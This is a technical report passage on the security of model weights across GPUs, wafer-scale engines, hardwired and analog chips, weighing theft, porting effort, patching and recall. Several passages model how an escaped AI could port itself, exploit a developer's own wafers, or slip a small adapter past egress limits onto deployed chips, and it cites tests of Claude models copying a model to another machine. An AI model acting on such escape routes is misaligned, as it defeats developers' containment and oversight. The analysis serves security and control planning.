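Checking would be easy if a correct port always gave identical output, but it doesn't. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a small example:

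(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with the large number that rounding removes it. A neural network adds up thousands of products for each intermediate result, and the order of addition differs between chips and between routines on the same chip. Fireworks AI compared two correct ways of summing results from eight GPUs and got slightly different probabilities for the next token. The text remained coherent, and the difference showed up only in a token-by-token comparison.

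Differences this small rarely matter to users, but an engineer who sees a discrepancy on a new chip has to work out whether it comes from rounding or from a mistake, and some mistakes are hard to see. When Shakudo ported K3, the released version of AMD's routines applied a common activation function (the formula that shapes each unit's output) instead of K3's own. The model loaded normally and produced fluent nonsense. At LMSYS, an early routine recalculated one quantity with a slightly different formula. Every output looked right while the model's internal state gradually drifted. The setup instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* warn that two conflicting settings on AMD chips can corrupt the output without an error message.

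Anthropic had trouble running Claude on different kinds of chips in 2025. It uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and in August and September users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic found three overlapping bugs, one that sent requests to the wrong servers and two that affected only TPUs.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a wrong setting on the TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third bug arose because Claude calculated next-token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits. The two precisions could produce different most likely tokens, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped altogether.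 Work on that problem exposed a fault in the compiler's shortcut for finding the top few tokens. This fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The weights were intact in all of these cases. Anthropic had the original code, its own tests and millions of users who could report problems, and it still took weeks to work out the causes. A thief who ported a stolen model would have less to compare it with, though the developer's public service would provide some reference answers. An escaped model might not notice that a bad port had damaged its reasoning.

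### Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Wafer-scale engines differ from GPUs much more than one GPU differs from another, and K3 shows what happens to a large model on them. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses it as a worked example. Rounding K3 up to 3 trillion weights, the calculation begins with the size of a layer:

3 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1,500 GB

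1,500 GB ÷ 93 layers ≈ 16 GB per layer

Each wafer has 44 GB of memory, which fits one or two of K3's layers depending on how much data the layer stores about earlier text. The 24 dense layers store data for every earlier token in every active conversation, so Cerebras puts only one on each wafer and uses the remaining 28 GB to cache that data. The other 69 layers use linear attention and store only a small, fixed-size summary of each conversation, so two fit on a wafer. The model therefore takes up 59 wafers, 24 for the dense layers and 35 for the linear-attention layers.

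The actual file is about 1,560 GB, slightly larger than the example assumes, but two average layers would still take up only 34 GB. Chieng also simplifies the layout, since in production Cerebras divides models into many more, much smaller stages.

Once the weights are on the wafers, they stay there. The first wafer runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces a token. Each wafer can start on another request while later wafers finish the earlier one. K3's basic intermediate result is a list of only 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes per token at 16 bits each. K3's layers also refer back to as many as eight stored results from earlier layers, which could raise the total to about 130 kilobytes. Each transfer between wafers takes roughly 2 microseconds, so 59 transfers take about 0.12 milliseconds. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to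 2,000 or more tokens a second for models of several trillion weights.

The same published weights also run on much more ordinary machines. vLLM's simplest recipe uses eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips, and the model only just fits in a single server of B300s. The measured speeds vary a great deal:

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI325X | About 10 | Shakudo |
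| 16 Nvidia H200 | 17 | User report on Moonshot AI's page |
| 16 Nvidia GB300 | 118, or 370 with drafting | vLLM |
| Cerebras wafers | 1,000 to 2,000 or more (company's figure for models of this class) | Chieng |

With drafting, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. LMSYS reached 423 tokens a second this way.

### Where the master copy is

The memory on a wafer is SRAM, a fast type that loses its contents when the power goes off. After a power cut, a repair or a software update, the operator has to reload the weights, so a lasting copy must be stored elsewhere. For K3, that copy is a set of 96 files that anyone can download.

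Cerebras's *Weight Streaming Execution* describes a training system that stores a model's weights outside the wafer, in a server called MemoryX. MemoryX sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time, so the complete model is never on the wafer during this kind of training. The wafer calculates how the weights should change and sends those corrections back to MemoryX. When Cerebras announced an earlier generation of the system, it put the maximum storage at 2.4 petabytes, enough for a model of 120 trillion weights.

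During inference, the model's weights are stored on the wafers, but an intruder has little reason to steal them from there, because the files the operator uses to load the wafers are complete and easier to read. A developer could encrypt those files so that only the wafers could decrypt them, but it could do much the same with GPUs that have suitable security features.

### Other models on more than one kind of chip

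K3's developer wanted people to run it everywhere. Companies that keep their weights secret also move models between chips, mainly because no single supplier can provide enough computing power.

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras hardware to selected customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the speed of its standard service. Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the weights stay on the chips and the layers run in a line across wafers, as in the K3 example. Cerebras found no loss of quality on GDP-Val, a test of knowledge work. Cerebras supplies the hardware and ran this test itself, but OpenAI also presents the two services as the same model at different speeds.

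Huawei has moved quickly to support models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Hours after DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems was "fully adapted" to run it, the South China Morning Post reported. The market research firm TrendForce reported that chips from the Chinese company Cambricon also ran V4 on the day of its release, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. The claims of support are plausible, since vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives public instructions for running an 8-bit version of the smaller V4 model on a single Huawei server, but it is less clear how well the models ran that day.

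V4 also had some problems at first on Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, found that Nvidia's own serving program worked poorly with V4 and had to repair some of the code. AMD's software had problems too. A new model design creates porting work on every chip, including the most popular ones.

OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip was meant to run language models from across the industry, and that early samples were already running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that OpenAI had introduced the model on Cerebras wafers in February. The same model has therefore run on two very different chip designs.

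In August OpenAI let outside analysts test its Jalapeño chip in its labs. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, judged it better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The chip cannot train new models, and OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, listed Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as parts of the company's supply alongside Jalapeño. A developer with four kinds of hardware has a strong reason to keep its models easy to move between them.

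### Three kinds of lock-in

Hardware lock-in is a matter of degree, though people often describe it as all or nothing. A model developed on one type of chip may be unable to run on another, may run there only slowly, or may run well after expensive porting work. These obstacles have different causes, and time or effort can remove some of them.

None of the models above is strictly locked to its hardware. K3 failed on the MI325X because the chip lacked the necessary instructions, but converting the weights solved the problem. Too little memory on a machine is a firmer limit, though adding more machines solves that. A digital model is generally locked to its hardware in the strict sense only if someone does it deliberately.

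Models often run slowly after a move to different hardware, and much of the slowness can come from software. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion weights that K3 uses for a token take up 52 GB. By the formula for memory-bound inference, eight MI325X chips, each rated at 6,000 GB per second, could in theory fetch those weights in about 1.1 milliseconds, enough for roughly 900 tokens a second. Shakudo measured about 10. No real system would reach 900, because the chips also have to coordinate at every layer, but a gap that large leaves a lot of room for better software. Shakudo had to switch off a standard speed-up because AMD's routines did not yet work with it.

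Wafers would stay ahead of GPUs even if GPU software improved. SemiAnalysis estimates that Cerebras's CS-3 machines can give each user about 2,000 tokens a second on leading models, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips can realistically give 100, with a theoretical maximum of 200. The GPU estimate looks too low for a service that prioritizes a single user, since vLLM and LMSYS measured 370 and 423 tokens a second for K3 on current Nvidia hardware. Compared with those measurements, wafers are about two to five times as fast. Their advantage grows when GPUs serve many users at once, as they normally do.

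How much work porting takes depends on how much other people have already done. Shakudo published its MI325X instructions eleven days after K3's release. It had to build the serving software from two unreleased sets of changes, but other programmers had already written those changes. DigitalOcean's launch took several teams, with help from Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and two software companies. K3's design was public, and many firms wanted to sell access to it.

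A thief with a secret model would have no such community. The weights alone might not be enough, because they do not necessarily record details such as K3's activation function, and a wrong guess can produce nonsense. The thief would also want the developer's code, which is so much smaller than the weights that an egress limit would do almost nothing to protect it.

#### Whether AI is making ports cheaper

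Writing kernels suits AI because it is specialised programming whose results a computer can test. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI uses its coding system Codex to find good routines for the Jalapeño chip and uses AI models to port competitors' models to it. The firm still considers the chip's immature software a weak point. AMD (2026) announced in July that it and Anthropic would use Claude to optimise AI programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up work on ROCm, AMD's chip software. It also introduced tools that help coding agents program its chips. These accounts give no figures for the engineering time saved.

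Palisade's tests are more informative about the trend. In them, successive Claude models improved rapidly at installing a working model on another machine. This was an easier task, because the models used existing software on Nvidia chips and did not have to write kernels for unfamiliar hardware.

New models also reach other companies' chips sooner than they used to, if TrendForce is right that the lag was once months. AI may be one reason. Others are shared programs such as vLLM, which spread one team's work to everyone else, and chip companies that assign engineers to a model before its release. In one case, an outside programmer improved one of K3's routines for Nvidia's H100, and within a day the vLLM team had tested the changes on newer chips and adapted them for its own program. Porting probably takes less effort than it used to, but the evidence does not show how much of that is due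 to AI.

If AI becomes good at writing kernels for new chips, an escaping model could port itself. It would have to be running on other hardware while it did so, either in the developer's data centre before it left or on rented GPUs. Lock-in that depends on a shortage of skilled programmers would then be least effective against the most capable models, which developers most need to contain.

### Whether wafers make theft harder

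There is a reasonable case that wafer-scale engines make a model harder for an intruder to copy. In the K3 example, an intruder who could read one wafer would get at most two of the 93 layers, whereas one server with eight B300s holds the entire model. The intruder would have to collect pieces from 59 wafers and work out how Cerebras's compiler had arranged them. Few outsiders know these machines well, and cutting the power erases everything on them.

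These obstacles protect only the copy on the wafers, and a thief can take the stored weight files instead. Sending those files out over a network takes as long as it would from a GPU data centre, because they are the same size. Adding wafers to an existing service could make theft slightly easier, since the operator has to make the weights available to another set of machines and more people may have to handle them. A developer that encrypted its master files and used only wafers would gain some protection, but most of it would come from the encryption.

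A thief can run the stolen weights without a wafer. K3's weights run on eight GPUs in one server, and the thief could convert other digital weights to run on GPUs, given the model's code and enough skill. The thief's hardware limits how fast the stolen copy can answer. With current Nvidia chips, the thief might get a few hundred tokens a second from a model of K3's size, and with older chips 10 or 20, while the developer's wafers produce 1,000 or more. The slower speed is a modest handicap for a state that wants to study the model or run many copies in parallel. It matters more when the faster system wins, such as in an attack on a computer network that defenders are trying to stop.

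An escaped model would face the same reduction in speed and probably could not get access to many wafers, because the machines are expensive and sit in a small number of data centres. One copy of a model of K3's size would need 59 wafers working together. But the number of wafers is growing. Techzine reported that OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power. If each wafer's machine draws about 25 kilowatts, that is enough for some 30,000 wafers, or about 500 copies of such a model, each serving many users at once. Most thieves could not get access to those machines, but a model that misused its developer's own computers might already be running on them.

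## Models built permanently into a chip

Taalas's HC1 has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuitry, where they stay until somebody destroys the chip. A Cerebras wafer, by contrast, loses its weights when the power goes off, and the operator has to reload them from a file. An intruder who takes over an HC1 server can use the model but finds no weights to copy. This prevents the usual way of stealing a model, but a thief could still copy the digital weights held by the developer or the factory, or carry the chip away.

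### How the HC1 stores its weights

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. They print each layer's pattern through a kind of stencil called a mask. In mask read-only memory, which game cartridges used in the 1980s, the printed pattern determines whether each position holds a one or a zero, so nobody can change the contents after the chip is made.

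The HC1 stores its weights in this kind of memory and does the arithmetic in the same place. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor stores four bits and performs the multiplication that goes with them. Taalas keeps the details secret, but Bajic describes the chip as fully digital, so its weights are exact numbers. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area current equipment can print as one chip.

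This design avoids the bandwidth limit in the formula for memory-bound inference. Even at 3 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 3 GB. A chip that fetched them from separate memory 17,000 times a second would need a bandwidth of 51,000 GB per second, about 15 times the H100's.

Taalas claims 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 from the company's public chatbot. The article lists 1,936 for Cerebras running the same model and about 230 for Nvidia's H200. The tenfold advantage Taalas advertises is therefore over Cerebras, its fastest competitor. Over an ordinary GPU like the H200, it is closer to 70-fold, much more than the tenfold figure Wright and colleagues give.

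The HC1 gets some of this performance by combining 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Taalas admits that the model is somewhat less accurate than it would be at higher precision. The company plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation, the HC2.

The chip also has some ordinary writable memory, which holds the cache for each conversation and any adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the original ones. The usual kind, a low-rank adapter, changes the output of a layer from Wx to

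y = Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the layer's input, W is the fixed matrix of weights, and A and B are two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter that squeezes the input down to 16 numbers adds only 131,072. The owner of an HC1 can therefore adjust the model's behaviour, within limits, although W itself never changes.

### Putting a new model on the chip

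According to The Next Platform, Taalas changes only two of the chip's metal layers for each new model, and customers can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, says that training a model costs 100 times as much as a customised run of chips. By that ratio, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training would pay another $10 million to hardwire the model.

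These are the company's own figures, and they may not hold for larger models. Kwon Seo-a (2026) reported for iNews24 in August that Taalas had developed its chip for the small Llama model and was still preparing products for larger ones. The next generation should hold 20 billion weights per chip. Kharya says that even a model with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips, but at that density one trillion weights would take 50 chips and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would take 140. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and need its own pattern in the two metal layers, so K3 would require at least 280 new masks.

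In August, about three months before the deal closed, AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It planned to add Taalas's technology to its line of AI accelerators and to build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. Three days after the closing, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew yet how the technology and the GPUs would fit together. Products could follow quickly. For example, SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip company Groq in December 2025 and unveiled a processor based on it the following March.

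AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, nevertheless expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models, according to Kwon. Hardwired chips may therefore assist GPUs, for example by running a small model that drafts tokens for a large model running on GPUs to check. The large model's weights would still be in GPU memory, where an intruder could copy them as easily as before.

### Weights in the wiring

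Wright and colleagues describe a more radical digital design, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, which encodes the weights in the routes that metal wires take through the chip. Wires can represent weights because heavily quantized weights have few possible values. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 3, 5 and 3. Its sum is

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ = 3(x₁ + x₃) + 5x₂

If a unit's first and third inputs both have a weight of 3, a designer could wire them to one adder, multiply its result by 3 and add the results for the other inputs. The adder each input is wired to then sets its weight, so the chip never has to look the weight up. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so even a unit with thousands of inputs would need at most 16 groups of inputs that share a weight.

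The designers predict from calculations that their proposed chip would be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. Like the HC1, which is a working chip, it would still use energy to move the cache.

### Glass that performs the whole computation

Wright and colleagues propose what they call a physical foundation model, in which a material would carry out the entire computation through its natural physical behaviour. Their example is a long glass rod. The manufacturer would vary the glass's refractive index, which determines how light bends, from point to point, and each point would act as one weight. A device at one end would encode the input in a laser pulse, and detectors at the other end would measure the output. With weak pulses, the rod could only perform a matrix multiplication, but strong pulses change how the glass affects light, which would allow the more complex transformations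 that a deep network needs.

The volume of glass follows from the wavelength of the light:

V = P × (λ/n)³

where P is the number of weights, λ is the wavelength (1,550 nanometres) and n is the refractive index of the glass (1.5). Each weight takes up a cube about a micrometre across, so a trillion weights fit into roughly one cubic centimetre. The paper also estimates the energy and time for one pass through the network:

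| Weights | Size of glass rod | Energy, glass | Energy, GPUs | Time, glass | GPUs needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 mm × 1 mm × 1 m | 0.1 millijoules | 1 joule | 0.1 microseconds | 6 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 millijoule | 1,000 joules | 1 microsecond | 5,200 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 millijoules | 1 million joules | 10 microseconds | 5.2 million |

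The last column assumes 8 bits per weight and 192 GB of memory per GPU. The energy advantage grows with model size, from ten-thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold. A GPU performs at least one operation per weight, so its energy use rises in proportion to the size of the model. The rod uses most of its energy creating and detecting light at its ends, and the number of input and output values grows only with the cube root of the number of weights.

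Nobody has built such a rod, and Wright and colleagues call the devices "purely hypothetical". The volumes leave out the lasers, modulators and detectors, and the cost estimates for that equipment could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that the glass loses very little light, which is less plausible over 100 metres than over one. Amplifiers along the rod would use more energy.

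The paper gives no figures for nanoelectronic versions because the results depended too much on the assumptions. For grids of fixed resistors, the energy per pass grew in proportion to anything from N to N⁴, where N is the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs might multiply the energy by anywhere from two to sixteen. Patterned conductors looked more efficient, but they may be unable to perform the right computations. The paper describes patterned semiconductors as more promising because small networks of impurity atoms in silicon have already performed logic and simple classification, though those experiments used tiny, adjustable devices.

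Training may be the hardest problem. Engineers would have to simulate the material to find a pattern that works, and most physical systems take far more computing to simulate than a matrix multiplication does. Even very efficient simulation would need too much computing somewhere between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ weights. To get past that limit, existing devices might help to design larger ones, or a digital "manager" model might coordinate thousands of trillion-weight devices. Manufacturing is also a problem, because a single bad defect could ruin a device. Even a working device would differ from the simulation, and perhaps from every other copy. Each copy might need its own small digital network to correct its output, which is close to Hinton's idea of mortal computation.

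A model with 10¹⁸ weights would be difficult to steal or spread even if a thief could read every weight perfectly. At 8 bits each, the weights would fill an exabyte (a billion GB), and Wright and colleagues calculate that transferring them at a terabit per second would take 90 days. To hold the weights, the thief would need about 80% of all the AI chip memory that existed in January 2026, assuming roughly 80 GB per H100-equivalent. The thief might also have to simulate how light moves through the glass, which would take much more computing than running an ordinary model of the same size. Distilling the model into a smaller one would be much more practical.

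### Recovering weights from a finished chip

During normal operation, a chip like the HC1 outputs only tokens. Software on the server can't copy the weights, as it can from a GPU's memory, unless the chip's designers provided a way to read them. Manufacturers often include test circuits to check that a chip's memory was made correctly, and a circuit that output the stored values would let an intruder copy the model. Taalas has published too little to show whether the HC1 has such a circuit. A developer with a secret model would want any such circuit permanently disabled before the chips left the factory.

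A well-equipped laboratory could try to read the weights from the chip's physical structure. Specialist firms take chips apart layer by layer, photograph each layer through a microscope and reconstruct the circuits, often for patent disputes. Hobbyists have recovered the programs of old arcade machines from mask read-only memory in a similar way. The HC1 would be much harder to read. Each weight takes up about a tenth of a square micrometre, with details too fine for an optical microscope, and an image of a single layer at a resolution of 10 nanometres would contain 8 trillion pixels. For a trillion-weight model spread over 50 chips, the laboratory would have to repeat the work 50 times.

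A state could probably recover the weights from a hardwired chip if it wanted the model badly enough, since the chips are digital and only two of their layers differ between models. It might not need to read every weight correctly. Brown and colleagues used further training to repair a small model badly damaged by compression, although random misreadings could do a different kind of damage. No one seems to have published an account of recovering a language model's weights from a hardwired chip, so any estimate of the cost is a guess.

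Wright and colleagues write that reverse engineering a physical foundation model would be "practically impossible at microscopic scales". They make this claim briefly, while discussing repair and disposal, and report no experiment to support it. The claim is plausible for glass, where each weight would be a slight variation deep inside a solid object. We can infer little from it about digital chips, whose weights can take only a few distinct values.

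Most thieves would find it easier to steal the design. A developer that ordered hardwired chips would send its weights to the chip company, which would turn them into mask patterns and send those to the foundry (TSMC, in the HC1's case). Three organisations would then have the model in digital form. For a trillion weights at 4 bits, the essential information is 500 GB, the same as in an ordinary weight file. An egress limit at the developer's data centre wouldn't protect the foundry's copy. Theft of the weights isn't a concern with the HC1 because Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. It would be if OpenAI or Anthropic ordered such chips for their own models, as The Next Platform imagines they might.

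### Taking the chip instead of the file

A thief could use the model without reading the weights. The HC1 comes on a card that draws about 200 watts and plugs into a standard server slot. With a compatible computer and Taalas's software, a stolen card should work as it did for its owner, without the porting that a stolen weight file might require. At 17,000 tokens a second, one card could also produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day for training an imitation of the model.

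The owner can notice that cards are missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. A thief also gets only one copy of the model for each complete set of cards stolen, and can't use those cards to make more. For a trillion-weight model, a set would be 50 cards, or five servers of ten, and a thief who missed one card would lack part of the network.

An escaping model would be in a worse position, since it can't physically take a card. It might not need to, however, if many identical chips were already in use elsewhere. The Next Platform suggests that customers might order between a few hundred thousand and a few million chips for one model. If a misbehaving copy gained access to some of these chips, it would only have to send its instructions and notes, and perhaps an adapter, because its weights would already be on them. For Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of the size described above,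 applied to every main matrix in the network, is about 84 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. An egress limit designed to stop a 500 GB file would let an adapter that small through in seconds.

The number of chips sold would largely determine how far a hardwired model could spread. If the developer kept every chip in its own buildings, a model that escaped would have no other hardware to run on. The developer would also have to wait for the factory to make more chips whenever it wanted more copies than its existing chips could run.

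### Patching and recall

Neither the model nor an intruder can rewrite weights that are part of a chip's circuitry, so inspectors can be confident that the weights they tested are the ones in use. With digital chips made from the same masks, the results for one working chip should apply to the rest. Testing one glass device would offer much less assurance about the others if the devices varied from copy to copy. With either kind of hardware, instructions and adapters could still change how the model behaves, and a model used in AI research could still influence the design of its successor.

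The same permanence makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose a developer finds that certain requests make its model give instructions for a dangerous weapon. If the model runs on GPUs, the developer can retrain it and replace the weights on all its servers. With a hardwired chip, the developer can filter requests, change the model's standing instructions or load a new adapter. Wright and colleagues mention similar remedies for physical foundation models, including prompts and retrained digital layers before and after the fixed part. These measures may stop the known requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the base weights, and a new kind of request might bring it out.

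Whoever controls the writable memory can also undo a repair made through it, and could load an adapter that removes the hardwired model's safety training, much as further training removes it from published models. Leaving out this memory would prevent such tampering, but the developer would lose one of its few ways to patch the model. The developer can keep control of the adapters in a data centre, but customers control them on cards they have bought.

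A full correction requires new chips. Taalas estimates two months to the first working cards, but replacing a large installed base would take longer. In the meantime, an operator with its own data centre can switch off the faulty chips and move customers to GPUs, though service would be slower. heise online reports that Taalas is aiming at data centres, not phones or other devices, so for now an operator is more likely to have this option. Wright and colleagues, however, hope that cheap fixed hardware would let large models run locally in many products.

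A manufacturer that had sold millions of such products could recall them, but many owners would ignore the recall. Even car recalls, which concern the owner's safety, leave many vehicles unrepaired. Selling hardwired models is still easier to undo than publishing weights, because the number of chips is finite and they eventually wear out. Wright and colleagues expect analog devices to degrade sooner than digital ones, and they suggest that glass ones could be melted down. An owner who wants to get rid of a hardwired model has to destroy the card, because the model can't be erased as it can from a GPU server before resale.

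## Analog chips programmed from a digital file

The owner of a programmable analog chip can erase its model and write in another, which isn't possible with a hardwired chip. The weights come from an ordinary digital file and are stored on the chip as the electrical properties of many tiny devices, each of which ends up slightly off its target value. These errors affect how well the model works on the chip and complicate any attempt to copy it back off.

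### One multiplication in an array

An analog array is a grid of wires with a small memory device at each crossing. Many of IBM's research chips use phase-change memory. IBM's *Inference and PCM Statistical Model* explains that each device contains a small amount of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when its atoms are disordered. A partly crystalline device has a conductance between those extremes, so its conductance can represent a weight. Other chips use flash memory or resistive memory (ReRAM).

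Suppose a layer receives the inputs 2 and 1 and has four weights:

first output = 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.0

second output = 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0

To do this sum on an array, let a weight of 1 be a conductance of 25 microsiemens and an input of 1 be 0.1 volts. A digital-to-analog converter puts 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second. The two devices in the first column have conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens, and those in the second column have 5 and 15. Multiplying each conductance by the voltage on its row and adding down the column gives the currents:

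column 1: 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 5.0 microamps

column 2: 5 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5 microamps

An analog-to-digital converter measures the two currents. An output of 1 corresponds to 2.5 microamps, so the chip reports 2.0 and 1.0. The converter rounds its measurements, since an 8-bit converter can distinguish only 256 levels. Conductances can't be negative, so many designs represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

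*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) assumes arrays of 512 rows and 512 columns, each of which performs all 262,144 of its multiplications in one step. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, typical of an 8-billion-weight model, would fill 64 of these arrays, and digital circuits would add up the partial results. The paper cites projections that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 for models that fit on them.

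Analog arrays suit weights because weights stay the same from one token to the next. The KV cache grows with every token, so an array that held it would need constant rewriting and would pick up new errors each time. In *Selective KV Cache Protection*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated storing the cache in analog arrays, using noise measured on hundreds of chips. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, doubled for Qwen3-8B from 10.6 to 21.5. Storing only the first few and most recent tokens digitally cut the average across nine models from 33.9 to 12.0, close to the 11.1 without noise. Most designs avoid the problem by running attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, on digital processors, so most analog accelerators are partly digital.

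### Why two chips give different answers

A chip sets a conductance by trial and error. It applies a pulse, measures the device and applies another pulse until the value is close enough. The difference that remains is the programming error, and it varies from device to device. Two chips programmed from the same file might end up like this:

| | Column 1 (microsiemens) | Column 2 (microsiemens) | Outputs |
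|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 and 10 | 5 and 15 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| Chip A | 21 and 9.5 | 5.5 and 16 | 2.06 and 1.08 |
| Chip B | 19 and 10.5 | 4.5 and 14.5 | 1.94 and 0.94 |

Errors of this size are realistic. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that other researchers fitted to a chip with 64 phase-change cores. The typical error is about 1.4% of the largest weight in the column for a weight near zero, about 5% for a weight half as large as the maximum, and higher still for the largest weights.

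Read noise is a random fluctuation in each measurement, so a single chip gives slightly different outputs when it repeats a calculation. Drift is a gradual change in conductance after programming, and in phase-change memory the conductance falls. If every device on Chip A lost 4% of its conductance, the chip's first output would fall from 2.06 to 1.98, and the chip could correct this by scaling up all its outputs. But real devices drift at different rates, so a single correction fixes only the average drift.

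*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a small language model, trained to tolerate noise and given this kind of correction, still scored 85 out of 100 on a reading test after ten years of drift. Operators of other models may need to rewrite the arrays from time to time, which requires a copy of the original file.

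### How well language models survive the move

Each error is small, but a language model passes its intermediate results through dozens of layers and then reuses its own output. The published results range from modest losses to near-total failure:

| Model | Test | Digital | Analog, unmodified | Analog, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | School maths | 74.8% | 51.2% | – |
| LLaDA-8B | School maths | 70.2% | 62.8% | – |
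| Phi-4 | Average of four tests | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | Average of nine tests | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Average of nine tests | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |

The first two rows come from a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips that Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Autoregression*. The analog chips only multiplied by fixed weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. Digital hardware did everything else, and the paper warns against concluding that the complete models ran on the chips. The last three rows come from simulations.

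Llama-3 lost nearly a third of its score on the cluster, while LLaDA lost about a tenth. Llama-3 writes from left to right and can't revise a word, so one wrong digit early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in a blank answer over many passes, starting with the words it predicts with the most confidence. To test whether the repeated passes were averaging out the noise, the researchers drew fresh noise for each pass, which gave no consistent benefit. Forcing small diffusion models to settle on a word early, however, made them diverge much more from the noise-free answer.

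Doubling the number of passes from 256 to 512 also helped. LLaDA then scored 74.1% digitally and 71.2% with the analog chips, though each answer took twice as long and used twice the energy. Analog hardware may therefore suit a different kind of model from the ones most developers now build.

#### Rearranging the weights

Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, on ReRAM chips with 6-bit output converters. One simulated day after programming, the model's accuracy had fallen almost to the level of guessing. They recovered nearly all of the loss without retraining, by changing how the arrays represent each layer.

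The method addresses the fact that all the weights on an array share one scale. A single very large weight takes up most of the range of possible conductances and squeezes the ordinary weights into what is left, where a given error in conductance does them more harm. A rotation can spread the large value out. For example, a suitable rotation turns four weights of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four weights that all have a size of 4, which halves the maximum. The complete rearrangement of a layer is

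Wx = Rₒᵀ (Rₒ W Rᵢᵀ) Rᵢ(x − μ) + Wμ

where W is the matrix of weights, x is the input, μ is the average input, and Rᵢ and Rₒ are rotations of the inputs and outputs. The array stores only the part in the first pair of brackets. Digital circuits subtract the average, rotate the inputs, undo the output rotation and add back Wμ, which they can calculate in advance. With perfect hardware, the two sides would be exactly equal. The extra steps add less than 1% to the model's operations.

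Large models recovered better than small ones, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to run large models this way. But Phi-4 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has tried the method on a physical chip with a model of that size.

#### Retraining for noise

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to tolerate errors. The original model first generates 20 billion tokens of text. A copy then learns to match the original's predictions on that text while the training software adds random noise to the copy's weights. The software also trims extreme weights after every step, which helped more than the noise.

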